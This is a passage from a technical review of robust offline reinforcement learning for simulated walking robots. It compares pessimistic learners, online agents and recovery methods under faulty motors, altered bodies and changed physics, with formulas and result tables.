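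RFQI matched DR-SAC in some tasks, but RFQI and FQI both did poorly in Pendulum and HalfCheetah even with unchanged physics. Cui and colleagues think this may be because BCQ restricts the policy to actions near the logged ones, and their logs contained many random actions. RFQI also took at least 11.3 times as long to train as FQI, since it adjusts $g$ 1,000 times for every update of $Q$. DR-SAC makes five such adjustments per update and took at most 2.6 times as long as SAC.

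*RobustRLlib* reports less favorable results for the field as a whole. It tested RFQI and seven other robust offline learners, along with robust online ones. Robust methods, online and offline together, outscored standard ones by an average of 10.3 normalized points under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 under the most severe. Methods did not reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for. RORL, the strongest offline method overall, was designed to withstand sensor noise. When only the dynamics changed, the best offline methods were those that learn a generative model of the robot and train on that model's predictions.

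*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests another learner, DROCO, under altered joint movement and body shape, and against an adversary that picks the least valuable next state within a small region. DROCO lost less performance than two other offline methods designed for logs that combine data from different robots. The changes to joints and body shape resembled the differences between the robots in its training data, so the result is weak evidence about changes that the log doesn't contain.

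### Why the ordinary penalty does not carry over

Subtracting the usual penalty for scarce data from a robust learner's value estimates does not protect against both missing data and changed physics, as Shi and Chi (2022) explain in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*. The data differ from what the policy will meet both because the policy chooses different actions and because the physics may change. In addition, an action's ordinary value depends linearly on the transition probabilities, but its worst-case value depends on them in a complicated, nonlinear way. A penalty designed for errors in the ordinary value can therefore be far too small for the worst-case value.

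Since slow fails 1 percent of the time, a log of 100 slow crossings has about a 37 percent chance of showing no failures. The ordinary estimate of slow's value is then 7, compared with 6.93 if the log shows one failure, a difference of only 0.07.

Suppose the learner takes the worst case over a KL set with radius 0.83, which is just large enough to include the slippery ground for fast crossings. A KL set can make an outcome more likely, but it cannot add one that has zero probability under the nominal model. If the log contains no failures, every model in the set gives failure zero probability, and slow's worst-case value is still 7. If the log contains one failure, the worst model raises the failure rate from 1 percent to about 31 percent, so that single record lowers the worst-case value by 2.2, to 4.8.

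Shi and Chi therefore use a different penalty:

$$b(s,a) = \min\left\{c\,\frac{H}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{\hat{P}_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},\; H\right\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $\sigma$ is the radius of the KL set, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in the log, $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ stands for logarithmic terms. The new quantity is $\hat{P}_{\min}(s,a)$, the smallest probability among the next states recorded in the log after this action. Rare outcomes make the penalty larger because the worst case may depend on them. If the logged frequencies match the true rates, $\hat{P}_{\min}$ is 0.01 for slow and 0.05 for fast, so slow needs five times as many records as fast to receive the same penalty.

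The formula doesn't help if a rare failure never appears in the log, because $\hat{P}_{\min}$ then doesn't account for it. Shi and Chi therefore prove their algorithm's guarantee only for logs long enough to include rare outcomes. The algorithm applies to tasks with a countable list of states and actions, so it can't be used directly on a walking robot. Shi and Chi also prove that when the radius is small, learning a robust policy needs at least as much data as learning an ordinary one.

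Their analysis also changes the coverage requirement. Jin and colleagues needed data only along the path of the best policy under nominal physics, whereas Shi and Chi need data on every state and action that the best robust policy would visit under any model in the uncertainty set. The two-legged robot's log must therefore include the postures a weak knee would cause, even though the engineers recorded it while the knee was healthy. A log of flawless walking might meet the first requirement but not the second.

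### Double pessimism

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn the two protections into one general rule. Their method allows the test environment to differ from the one that produced the log, and solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal{P}}}\;\min_{\tilde{P}\in\Phi(P)}\;J_{\tilde{P}}(\pi)$$

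The confidence region $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ contains the transition rules that could plausibly have produced the log. For each such rule $P$, the set $\Phi(P)$ contains the changed versions of $P$ that the policy might meet at test time. The first minimum covers uncertainty about the nominal physics, and the second covers changes to it. More data shrink $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ but do not shrink $\Phi(P)$, so a learner that uses both minimums keeps its protection against rain no matter how many dry crossings the log contains.

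In the yard example, each minimum rules out a different bad choice. Suppose the log is large enough to estimate the values of fast and slow accurately, and the network extrapolates a value of 8 for sprinting on slippery ground. The table shows how four learners would value each action.

| Action | No protection | Missing data only | Changed ground only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
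| Slow | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Sprint | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Choice | Sprint | Fast | Sprint | Slow |

Sprint is worth 0 in the second and fourth columns because the log is consistent with it always failing. The learner that considers only the changed ground relies on the network's estimate for sprinting and makes the same mistake as the learner with no protection. Without protection against missing data, planning for the worst-case physics may therefore fail even on dry ground. The learner with both protections picks slow, because the example again assumes that its set accurately describes how rain affects each action.

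Blanchet and colleagues prove that their learned policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes in the log. Like Shi and Chi, they need the log to cover the states that the best robust policy would reach under the changed models. Their result also applies to tasks with infinitely many states, including some with neural-network models, where a penalty based on counting visits wouldn't work.

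They list RFQI among the methods with only one source of pessimism. This is accurate for its theory, which assumes that the log covers everything any policy might do under nominal physics, so no important data are missing. The program that Panaganti and colleagues ran also had BCQ's restriction to familiar actions, so it combined both protections. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC have no counterpart to $\Phi(P)$. If they turn out to be robust to changed physics, the reason must be something else, such as a log of cautious behavior or a network that generalizes well.

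## How offline policies compare with online agents and behavior cloning

CQL, IQL and TD3+BC aren't designed to handle a weak motor, so only experiments can show how they cope with one. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, by Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. It compares three pessimistic offline learners with three online agents on simulated robots with faulty motors. The offline policies usually lost more of their return, but the gap depended heavily on the robot, the fault and the logged dataset. The experiment didn't include behavior cloning, and there is much less evidence on how offline policies compare with it.

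### Faulty motors on three robots

The offline learners were BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL, and each trained on the D4RL expert logs for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The online agents were PPO, SAC and TD3, which collected their own data on healthy robots. The three robots have 3, 6 and 8 motors. In each test episode, the experimenters scaled the command to motor $i$ by a fixed factor:

$$a_i' = (1+\delta_i)\,a_i$$

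The numbers $\delta_i$ stay fixed throughout an episode, so each set of them amounts to a change in physics. For Hopper and HalfCheetah they lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so a motor delivers between 70 and 130 percent of the commanded torque. For Ant they lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues tested each policy under three conditions. In the normal condition, every $\delta_i$ is zero. In the random condition, they draw the factors uniformly from the range. In the adversarial condition, they use differential evolution to search for the set of factors, or fault, that lowers the policy's return most. The search starts with 45 random faults for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant. In each round, for each existing fault, it builds a new one by adding the scaled difference between two faults to the worst fault found so far and mixing in parts of the existing one. It runs the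 policy under both and keeps whichever gives the lower return. After 30 rounds on Hopper, the search has tried about 1,350 faults. It needs only the policy's returns, so it works on a policy that has already finished training.

The table shows returns averaged over 1,000 trials and over the three learners in each group. The last two columns give retained return, calculated from those averages.

| Robot | Learners | Normal | Random | Adversarial | Retained, random | Retained, adversarial |
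|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 64% | 15% |
| | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 67% | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 72% | 6% |
| | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 83% | 58% |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | 69% | below zero |
| | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 74% | 25% |

Under random faults, the online agents kept a larger share of their return than the offline policies on all three robots, but the gaps are only 3, 12 and 5 percentage points. Much of the difference on two of the robots comes from PPO, which kept 96 percent of its return on HalfCheetah and 87 percent on Ant. Without PPO, the online agents kept 77 percent on HalfCheetah and 67 percent on Ant, and on Ant the offline learners kept slightly more. The paper's conclusion that offline methods are significantly more vulnerable to random faults therefore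 rests on fairly small differences. Despite keeping a smaller share, the offline policies earned about 1,800 more return than the online agents on HalfCheetah with randomly faulty motors.

The damage from faults also varies widely between trials, which the averages don't show. TD3+BC on Hopper earned an average of 3,597 with healthy motors and 2,027 with random faults, where the standard deviation across trials was 1,394. Those figures would fit a robot that hops almost normally in half the faulty trials, earning about 3,420, and falls early in the other half, earning about 630. The 56 percent of return that the policy retained may therefore be an average over faults that barely affect it and faults that make it fall.

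Under adversarial faults, the gap between offline policies and online agents is large on HalfCheetah and Ant. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies kept almost none of their return, while PPO kept 88 percent, TD3 52 percent and SAC 37 percent. On Ant, the offline returns fell below zero, which is possible because the reward subtracts penalties for motor effort and contact forces. Hopper shows no gap, but the test could hardly distinguish the policies there because the search found a fault that made the robot fall under each of the six. Every policy earned between 282 and 487 on Hopper, and TD3+BC earned about what it normally collects in 120 steps.

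### Why the gap is hard to attribute

The offline policies also performed better than the online agents under normal conditions, scoring 50 percent more on HalfCheetah. TD3+BC, which learned from an expert SAC agent's log, reached 11,713, while the SAC agent that Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues trained for the comparison reached only 7,664. The offline policies had therefore learned from a faster runner than the online agents they were compared with, and a fast gait may leave less room for error.

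The online agents on HalfCheetah fit that explanation, since PPO was the slowest and retained the most, while SAC was the fastest and retained the least. But three agents are very little evidence, and speed can't explain the result on Ant, where the online agents scored higher than the offline policies with healthy motors and retained more with faulty ones. A useful control would be to give the same faulty motors to the SAC agent that recorded the expert log. If it collapsed too, the offline policies' fragility would come from the gait they copied.

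The adversarial search also gave each policy a different fault. This is a reasonable way to measure each policy's worst case, but it doesn't show how two policies cope with the same fault, such as a weak knee. The search may also have come closer to the true worst case for some policies than for others.

Fault strength also matters. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues chose it by testing offline policies, trained on expert logs, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. For Hopper and HalfCheetah they picked 0.3, where the damage leveled off, and for Ant they picked 0.5, where the return fell below zero. In a later experiment, the same kind of Ant policies averaged 1,689 under adversarial faults at strength 0.3 and kept 38 percent of their return. The paper gives no results for the online agents on Ant at that strength.

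The printed test procedure probably contains a mistake. It uses the disturbed command to compute the reward but the original command to compute the robot's next state, so as written, the disturbance would not affect how the robot moves. Hopper's reward depends on the command only through a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared commands. With three commands between −1 and 1, increasing all of them by 30 percent adds at most about 0.002 to the penalty per step, or 2 points in a full episode. TD3+BC lost about 1,570 points, so the disturbed commands must have reached the motors in the actual experiments.

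With 1,000 trials, the standard error of TD3+BC's mean of 2,027 on Hopper is about 44, so chance differences between trials can't explain the larger gaps. But the standard deviations measure only the spread between trials, not how much the results would change if the experimenters retrained each policy with a different random seed.

The experiment also left out CQL. All three offline learners are pessimistic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of learning from a fixed log.

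### Expert logs and medium logs

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues then trained the same three offline learners on the medium and medium-expert logs, so only the data differ in this comparison. The table gives the average return under adversarial faults, with retained return in brackets.

| Robot | Offline, expert log | Offline, medium-expert log | Offline, medium log | Online agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
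| Hopper | 376 (15%) | 462 (20%) | 649 (37%) | 426 (14%) |
| HalfCheetah | 595 (6%) | 1,817 (19%) | 3,281 (59%) | 4,180 (58%) |
| Ant | −1,280 | 1,459 (34%) | 1,711 (43%) | 1,427 (25%) |

The Hopper figure given here for the medium-expert log differs from the published one. The paper reports averages of 1,262 under random faults and 700 under adversarial faults, but the results it lists for the three learners average 1,359 and 462. The correction changes the ranking under adversarial faults, because an average of 700 would make the medium-expert log the best of the three for Hopper, while 462 puts it between the other two.

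Offline policies trained on the medium log retained at least as large a share of their return as the online agents on every robot. On Hopper and Ant, they also earned higher returns under adversarial faults. Under random faults, they kept 80 percent of their return on Hopper, 92 percent on HalfCheetah and 82 percent on Ant, while the online agents kept 67, 83 and 74 percent. These policies also learned offline, with the same algorithms, which counts against the paper's claim that the vulnerability "stems primarily from the offline setting itself".

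The choice of log also mattered more than the choice of pessimistic learner. On HalfCheetah under adversarial faults, replacing the expert log with the medium one raised the average return by about 2,700, while the best of the three learners trained on the expert log beat the worst by about 1,000. This supports the view that robustness depends mainly on the data.

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage. They measured coverage by sorting the state-action pairs from the expert and medium logs into 100 clusters of similar pairs. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the medium log covered the clusters more evenly than the expert log. On Hopper, which gained least from the medium log, the two logs were nearly identical by this measure.

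Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. The medium-expert log contains all of the medium log, so it covers at least as many situations, yet on every robot, policies trained on it did worse on average under adversarial faults. This is probably because these learners use rewards to favor better actions, so when a log contains both a cautious gait and a fast one, they move toward the fast one and take on its weaknesses. There were exceptions, such as TD3+BC on Ant, which scored 1,837 after training on the medium-expert log and 1,206 after training on the medium log.

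Pace is another possible explanation. On HalfCheetah, policies trained on the medium log earned 5,536 with healthy motors, about half as much as those trained on the expert log. On Hopper, the medium log didn't have measurably better coverage, but retained return still rose from 15 to 37 percent, while nominal return fell by about a third. Separating pace from coverage would require two logs recorded at the same speed, one with a wider variety of situations.

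On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the medium log's advantage is also limited to severe faults. Under random faults on HalfCheetah, policies trained on the expert log earned 7,756, compared with 5,103 for those trained on the medium log, and the expert log did better on Hopper too. An operator who expects ordinary wear would choose the expert log for those two robots. On Ant, the results under random faults were close, at 3,090 for the expert log and 3,247 for the medium log.

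### Training on disturbed commands

Online agents often become more robust by training with disturbed actions, so Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues tried something similar offline. They scaled the commands in the expert log, either randomly or by the worst-case factors they had found for each learner, and trained on the altered log. With the scaling strength set to 0.3 for all three robots, neither version improved robustness much.

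| Robot | Expert log used | Normal | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Original | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| | Randomly scaled | 2,525 | 1,619 | 444 |
| | Adversarially scaled | 454 | 523 | 333 |
| HalfCheetah | Original | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| | Randomly scaled | 8,687 | 6,260 | 437 |
| | Adversarially scaled | 857 | 1,805 | 21 |
| Ant | Original | 4,467 | 4,008 | 1,689 |
| | Randomly scaled | 4,438 | 3,982 | 2,036 |
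| | Adversarially scaled | 1,069 | 1,459 | 233 |

Training on the adversarially scaled log ruined the policies even for healthy robots. The experimenters changed the logged commands but not the movements that followed, so the log paired each altered command with the outcome of the original one. Suppose a knee command of 0.5 moved the knee ten degrees. After scaling by 0.7, the log pairs a command of 0.35 with that ten-degree movement. A policy trained on this log issues 0.35, which moves a healthy knee only about seven degrees. A knee with 70 percent strength moves about five degrees, because its motor delivers only about 0.25. A log recorded on the weak robot would instead pair the ten-degree movement with a command of about 0.71. Training on the altered log therefore made the policies issue weaker commands, which added to the effect of the fault.

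On all three robots, the policies trained on adversarially scaled commands did better with random faults than with healthy motors. Some random faults probably canceled part of the error that the policies had learned from the altered log.

Random scaling did less damage, probably because scaled-up and scaled-down commands largely cancel out when a learner averages over similar situations. IQL on HalfCheetah was an exception, and its normal return fell from 9,316 to 3,618. Ant's average under adversarial faults rose from 1,689 to 2,036, but according to the paper, gains of this size are not clear evidence of better robustness.

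Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to their altered logs, which lack the rewards and next states that the disturbed commands would have produced. None of the logs contained a compensating command together with its true result, so the experiment doesn't show that offline learners can't learn to compensate for a weak motor. In later work, Ayabe and colleagues instead continued training online with disturbed actions.

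### Altered masses, joints and legs

Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) altered the robots' bodies in more than a hundred ways in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*. They trained MOPO, the model-based learner that penalizes uncertainty, on a log from the standard HalfCheetah. They then multiplied the robot's mass and its joint damping (resistance to movement in the joints) by factors from 0.25 to 1.75, giving 49 combinations.

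Near the standard settings, MOPO did about as well as before, and it earned slightly more with 75 percent of the normal mass. At one extreme of the grid, its return often fell below 1,000, which means the robot barely moved forward. MOPO's penalty covered only uncertainty about the standard robot.

Ball and colleagues kept the penalty and added simulated changes in physics. Their method, AugWM, takes transitions from the log and the learned model and rescales the change in state:

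$$s' \;\rightarrow\; s + z \odot (s'-s)$$

$z$ is a vector with one random factor for each state variable, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If a command would have moved the knee ten degrees and the factor for the knee angle is 0.6, the policy trains as if the knee had moved six degrees. The policy also receives $z$ as an input, so it can learn a different response for each kind of robot.

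The program has to estimate $z$ at test time, while the robot moves. It fits a simple linear model to the changes in state observed since the episode began, and divides that model's prediction by the change the standard robot would have shown. If the knee moves six degrees where the standard robot's would move ten, the estimate is 0.6. The linear model became accurate within 100 steps, and the program doesn't need rewards.

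Ball and colleagues also tried rescaling the current and next states together, a technique from research on variation in what a robot observes. This did worse than MOPO without any augmentation, so training on distorted readings did not prepare the policy for a robot that moves differently. Rescaling only the next state helped, and rescaling the change in state helped most.

The table shows returns averaged over all 49 settings for HalfCheetah and 25 settings for Walker2d.

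| Log | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, AugWM | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, AugWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,303 | 2,818 | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed (medium-replay) | 3,447 | 3,948 | 946 | 1,317 |
| Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium-expert | 1,590 | 2,885 | 1,062 | 2,521 |

AugWM scored higher than its baseline in all eight comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. Both use the same penalty for uncertainty, so the gains come from training with altered movement. RFQI likewise improved on a baseline that was just as cautious about missing data.

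The gains were largest on the medium-expert logs and close to zero on the medium log for HalfCheetah. MOPO earned less across the altered HalfCheetahs after training on the medium-expert log than after training on any other log, even the random one. This resembles the fragility that Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues saw after training on expert data, but the averages don't include MOPO's return on the standard robot for each log, so we can't calculate how much of its return it retained.

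AugWM improved less on MOPO when the body changed more. On an Ant with one crippled leg, MOPO earned 1,370 and AugWM 1,680. With two crippled legs, they earned 700 and 795. AugWM's estimate of $z$ slightly hurt performance when HalfCheetah's limbs changed size. With larger limbs, for example, the policy earned 4,968 with the estimate and 5,194 with every factor set to 1.

Ball and colleagues also changed the physics in the middle of an episode, which is closest to a motor failing while a robot walks. After 500 steps on the standard HalfCheetah, they cut the mass to 75 percent and the damping to half. MOPO kept applying the same force, and the lighter robot fell forward. AugWM's reward also dropped, but once it had updated its estimate of $z$, its reward per step was higher than before the change.

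One test of AugWM included an online agent, SAC, trained directly on a HalfCheetah with 1.5 times the normal mass and damping. A version of AugWM that used the true values of $z$ did better than SAC, although its model came from the standard robot. However, SAC trained for only 100,000 steps, and computing the true $z$ required access to both robots, which an engineer with only logged data wouldn't have. The main comparisons cover only MOPO and AugWM, without an online agent or behavior cloning.

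*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* tests policies on robots with restricted joints and altered bodies. The researchers trained IGDF, an offline learner that combines logs from two robots, on a million transitions from an ordinary Hopper and another million from a Hopper with restricted joints. When they also restricted the test robot's joints, IGDF lost 41 percent of its performance at the medium level and 72 percent at the hardest. When trained with only a tenth of the ordinary robot's log, it lost more at every level. They suggest that a policy trained on a small log overfits to the physics in it.

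The next experiment compared DROCO with IGDF and a similar learner called OTDF on HalfCheetah, with the second training log taken from a robot with restricted joints. The scores below are calculated from each method's score on the unchanged robot and the reported percentage losses.

| Method | Unchanged robot | Slightly altered body | Strongest adversarial disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | about 39 | about 42 |
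| OTDF | 79.6 | about 30 | about 21 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | about 10 | about 8 |

DROCO scored lower than OTDF before the robot changed and higher afterward. The training data included restricted joints but no altered bodies, so the body test is a better measure of robustness to unfamiliar physics. Slightly restricting the joints cut DROCO's score by 19 percent, and slightly changing the body shape cut it by 42 percent. All three methods hand their data to a standard offline learner such as IQL, so the differences come mainly from how each one treats the data from the other robot. For that data, DROCO uses the worst case over plausible next states.

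### The missing comparison with behavior cloning

A short literature search that included 2026 papers found no experiment that compares CQL, IQL or TD3+BC with behavior cloning under the same changed physics, though one may exist. Kumar, Hong and colleagues compared CQL with cloning on several kinds of logged data, but they kept the physics unchanged.

The closest test is an appendix to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*. GEM trains its value functions much as IQL does, and its policy by weighted cloning. The policy can represent several distinct good actions for the same state, where an ordinary one might average them into a poor compromise. When the robot has to act, GEM samples up to about a thousand candidate actions and picks the one with the highest score:

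$$\text{Score}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Std}_i\left[Q_i(s,a)\right] + w\,z_s(a)$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the average estimate of several Q-networks, and the second term lowers the score when the networks disagree. The last term uses a separate model of the logged actions to measure how familiar the action is relative to the other candidates for the same state. Suppose one candidate has an average value of 100, a disagreement of 2 and average familiarity, and another has a value of 103, a disagreement of 6 and a familiarity two standard deviations below average. With $\lambda = 1$ and $w = 0.4$, they score 98 and 96.2, so GEM chooses the first, whereas it would choose the second without the two penalties.

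Wang and colleagues multiplied the masses of the robot's parts at test time and ran GEM and a behavior cloning policy without retraining either. They plot average scores against the change in mass for the walking robots and two sets of maze tasks. They don't state in the text how much the scores fell or whether GEM or cloning held up better. Every method scored close to zero in the Ant robot's mazes, and they draw no conclusions from those tasks.

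Even if GEM clearly outperformed behavior cloning under a heavier body, that wouldn't show that pessimism was the cause. Unlike cloning, GEM also uses rewards, has a more flexible policy and searches through many candidates before each action, and any of these differences could explain the advantage.

Other recent studies change gravity or friction but address a different question. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for learning across different physics, includes robots with 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the normal friction, along with changes to gravity, joints and body shape. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) and *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) use such changes too, but they give the learner a small log from the altered robot during training, so it learns about the new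 physics in advance.

Xia and colleagues compare their method with IQL but not with behavior cloning. On HalfCheetah, IQL scored 12.9 at a tenth of normal gravity, 43.7 at half, 31.1 at double and 20.9 at five times normal. Their method scored 71.1 at five times normal gravity but slightly less than IQL at double. So even with some data from the new physics, the better method depended on the size of the change.

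### Varying only the amount of pessimism

The same short search found no study that varied one learner's pessimism coefficient and measured the results under changed physics. Researchers have varied such coefficients under unchanged test conditions. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (DROCO) uses a coefficient $\beta$ to set how strongly the learner penalizes data from the other robot. The paper reports the best results at $\beta = 0.1$ on one Hopper task and at $\beta = 1$ on one Walker2d task. Its main sweep doesn't test whether a higher $\beta$ would reduce the losses from altered joints or bodies.

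GEM makes such a test unusually easy, because an engineer can change $\lambda$ and $w$ without retraining anything. Wang and colleagues removed each penalty separately on unchanged robots and mazes. Without the familiarity term, the average score fell from 76.9 to 65.3, and the share of highly unfamiliar actions rose from 0.7 to 21.7 percent. Removing the penalty for disagreement lowered the score by about 2 points. These results show that staying near familiar actions helps when the physics stays the same. Wang and colleagues report no tests with heavier or lighter robots, which would show whether the benefit survives a change in physics.

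TD3+BC would allow a more direct experiment. At $\alpha = 0$ its objective contains only the cloning term, which makes it behavior cloning, and raising $\alpha$ gives the value function more influence. Engineers could train policies at several values of $\alpha$ on the same log, then test them all with the same set of weakened motors. If returns under those faults barely changed with $\alpha$, the log would matter more than the learning algorithm. A peak at a moderate $\alpha$ would suggest that the value function adds protection that cloning lacks. If robustness kept improving well beyond the usual $\alpha$ of 2.5, the cloning constraint would be limiting robustness. The engineers would also need to report returns with healthy motors at every $\alpha$, because a weak policy can retain a large share of its return under faults and still perform poorly.

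## Whether recovery can be learned from a fixed dataset

Several groups have tried to teach recovery from the log alone, either by training the policy in states outside the log or by steering it back toward states in the log. These methods help a policy return to familiar states after noise, a push or an unusual starting position. But the log shows only how a healthy knee responds to commands, so they can't teach the policy how a weak one responds. Letting the policy practice online with faulty motors works better, but it gives up the safety of learning from a log.

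### Returning to the logged states

State deviation correction (SDC), a method from 2022, creates unfamiliar states by adding noise to logged ones. As Mao and colleagues describe it, SDC fits two models to the log. The dynamics model $M$ predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the transition model $N$ predicts which states usually follow a given state, whatever the action. For each logged state $s$, SDC adds a little random noise to get $\hat{s}$ and uses $M$ to predict where the policy's action would lead from there. It then trains the policy to make that prediction resemble the states that normally follow $s$:

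$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\left[\mathrm{MMD}\left(M(\cdot|\hat{s},\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})),\; N(\cdot|s)\right)\right]$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two probability distributions.

In the invented leaning-robot example, the lean follows $x' = 1.2x + u$ and the log covers leans of up to 0.1. At a lean of 0.1, the logged controller commands −0.08, which brings the lean down to 0.04. If SDC shifts that state to 0.12, the dynamics model predicts a next lean of $0.144 + u$, so the policy learns to command −0.104, which also brings the lean to 0.04. A network that just repeated the −0.08 command would leave the lean at 0.064.

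SDC deals with unfamiliar states but not with unfamiliar actions, so it also needs CQL's penalty. When Mao and colleagues removed that penalty, SDC's value estimates diverged early in training. With the penalty, SDC scored 714.6 in total over twelve D4RL walking datasets, compared with 708.9 for CQL. On one of those datasets, SDC took 420 minutes to train and CQL took 250. Recovery training made little difference to the total score while the physics stayed the same.

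### Deciding where to return

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) object in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that returning to the data may not be the best response. If a push leaves a robot moving faster than it ever did in the log, returning to a logged state means slowing down. Their method, C-CQL, therefore tries to balance returning to the data against collecting reward.

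C-CQL uses an inverse dynamics model $I$, which estimates the action that would take the robot from one given state to another. For a perturbed state $\hat{s}$ and the logged next state $s'$, the model proposes an action. C-CQL raises the Q-value of that action and lowers the Q-value of the action that the policy currently prefers:

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s},s'}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim I(\cdot|\hat{s},s')}\left[Q(\hat{s},a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})}\left[Q(\hat{s},a)\right]\right]$$

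On unperturbed states, this is CQL's penalty. Jiang and colleagues argue that, for small perturbations, the method is approximately SDC with the immediate reward added to its objective. Their proof assumes that the logged controller could get from any state to any other in one step, which a walking robot can't do, so the result is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

CQL, SDC and C-CQL were trained on medium-expert logs, then tested with noise added to the robots' state readings. The table compares their scores without noise and with the largest noise, between 0.05 and 0.1.

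| Robot | Test | CQL | SDC | C-CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No noise | 62.4 | 101.3 | 99.1 |
| | Large noise | 42.1 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | No noise | 98.7 | 105.3 | 112.9 |
| | Large noise | 52.0 | 95.6 | 106.7 |
| Hopper | No noise | 111.0 | 112.9 | 113.2 |
| | Large noise | 74.5 | 74.3 | 71.0 |

Both recovery methods lost much less performance than CQL on Walker2d and somewhat less on HalfCheetah, but neither helped on Hopper. C-CQL did better than SDC on Walker2d and slightly worse on the other two robots, so support for the objection to SDC is mixed. The test favors both methods because they trained on states with the same kind of noise, and it covers only sensor noise, not changed physics.

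Mao and colleagues have a related objection. A log may contain many poor states, and a robot gains little by returning to one of them. Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to return to valuable logged states:

$$\max_\pi\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s,\pi(s))\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\left[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\left\|M(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s}))-s'\right\|^2\right]$$

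The first term favors actions with high Q-values. The second measures how far the policy's predicted next state is from the logged one, and gives more weight to next states that improve on the current state. The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the policy for increasing this distance. Mao and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 5$ for every dataset.

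In the earlier example of ten logged stumbles in almost the same posture, two end in a recovery worth 1 and eight in a fall worth 0. SDC steers the policy toward the states that usually follow, so recoveries make up 20 percent of its target. SCAS gives them about 97 percent of the weight. In the experiments, setting SCAS's $\alpha$ to 0, which weights all logged next states equally, clearly hurt performance, and so did raising it to 10.

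SCAS is also pessimistic about actions. Mao and colleagues prove, for a countable set of states and actions, that the best policy for the second term takes only logged actions in logged states. This explains why SCAS doesn't need CQL's penalty. In their tests, its value estimates stayed close to the true returns. Its constraint is looser than TD3+BC's because it applies to where an action leads, not to the action itself.

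The recovery training covers only states very close to the logged ones. Mao and colleagues rescaled the state variables in most datasets to a standard deviation of 1, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. In their maze tests, noise of 0.001 or 0.01 worked best, and noise of 1 caused large losses. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend noise of at most 0.002 for Walker2d and 0.005 for Hopper. A robot mid-stumble may be hundreds of times further from the logged states than this noise reaches, so its recovery still depends on how the network generalizes.

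### SCAS under disturbances

Mao and colleagues tested recovery in two ways, of which disturbing the motor commands is closer to changed physics. They trained policies on standard D4RL logs and then added Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 to the motor commands, which normally lie between −1 and 1. They varied the number of disturbed steps per episode and ran TD3+BC, CQL, SDC and SCAS five times each. SCAS scored higher than the others at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the disturbance grew. Mao and colleagues show these results as curves, without giving numbers for the size of the gap.

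This is evidence that a learner can learn some recovery behavior from a fixed log. But the noise averages out to zero and lasts only for a set number of steps, so it acts more like a series of shoves than a weak motor. The test also included neither IQL nor behavior cloning, so it can't show whether the pessimistic baselines recovered better than a plain copy of the logged behavior.

The other test did include IQL and behavior cloning (BC). In it, a simulated point robot moves around a rectangular area toward a goal. Mao and colleagues deleted every transition that touched one corner region, a quarter of the area, and then started the robot inside it. Over 1,000 test episodes, SCAS left the missing region faster and scored higher than BC, TD3+BC, CQL, MOPO and IQL. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to get out, while IQL took 37.7, and their normalized scores were 572 and 335. IQL's score also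 varied far more between training runs.

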